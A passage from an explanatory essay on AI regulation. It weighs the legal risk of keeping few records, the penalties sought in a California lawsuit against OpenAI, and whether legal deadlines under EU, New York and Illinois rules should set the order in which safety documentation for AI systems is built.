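Keeping fewer records carries its own legal risk, though some executives will conclude that it is safer. Their worry is reasonable, since a record of an ignored warning may be the most damaging document a company has. But Bonta alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. A company that didn't record its reasons also has little evidence to offer if someone accuses it of having had none. Once a company expects a lawsuit, American courts can penalise it for destroying relevant evidence.

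The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, so the total is hard to estimate. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how it operates, which could affect OpenAI much more than the penalties.

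### Should legal order set engineering order?

A company has good reason to do the legally required work first. A vendor without the technical documentation the EU requires can't sell its screener there, however good its other records are. The law also gives some weight to the interests of applicants and patients, who have no say in a company's own calculation of gains and losses.

Legal deadlines are a poor guide to danger, though. The EU postponed the rules for hiring systems by 16 months, but that did not reduce the risk to applicants. The coding agent has few duties under the high-risk rules, and the states' incident definitions would not cover most of the damage it could do. The fines are also too small to base priorities on. In New York and Illinois, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it.

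The larger problem is that laws tend to name the document that has to be written last. Suppose the coding agent's developer is large enough for New York's law to apply. It needs a transparency report by release. That report summarises risk assessments, which rely on evaluations that nobody can interpret without transcripts. If the engineers started with the report because it has the legal deadline, they would have nothing reliable to put in it. They should build the transcripts first and plan to finish all the records by that deadline.

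So the law is better at setting which records must exist by launch than the order in which to build them, though it could move closer to the engineering order. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards, including by adding a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation, when the July break-in happened.
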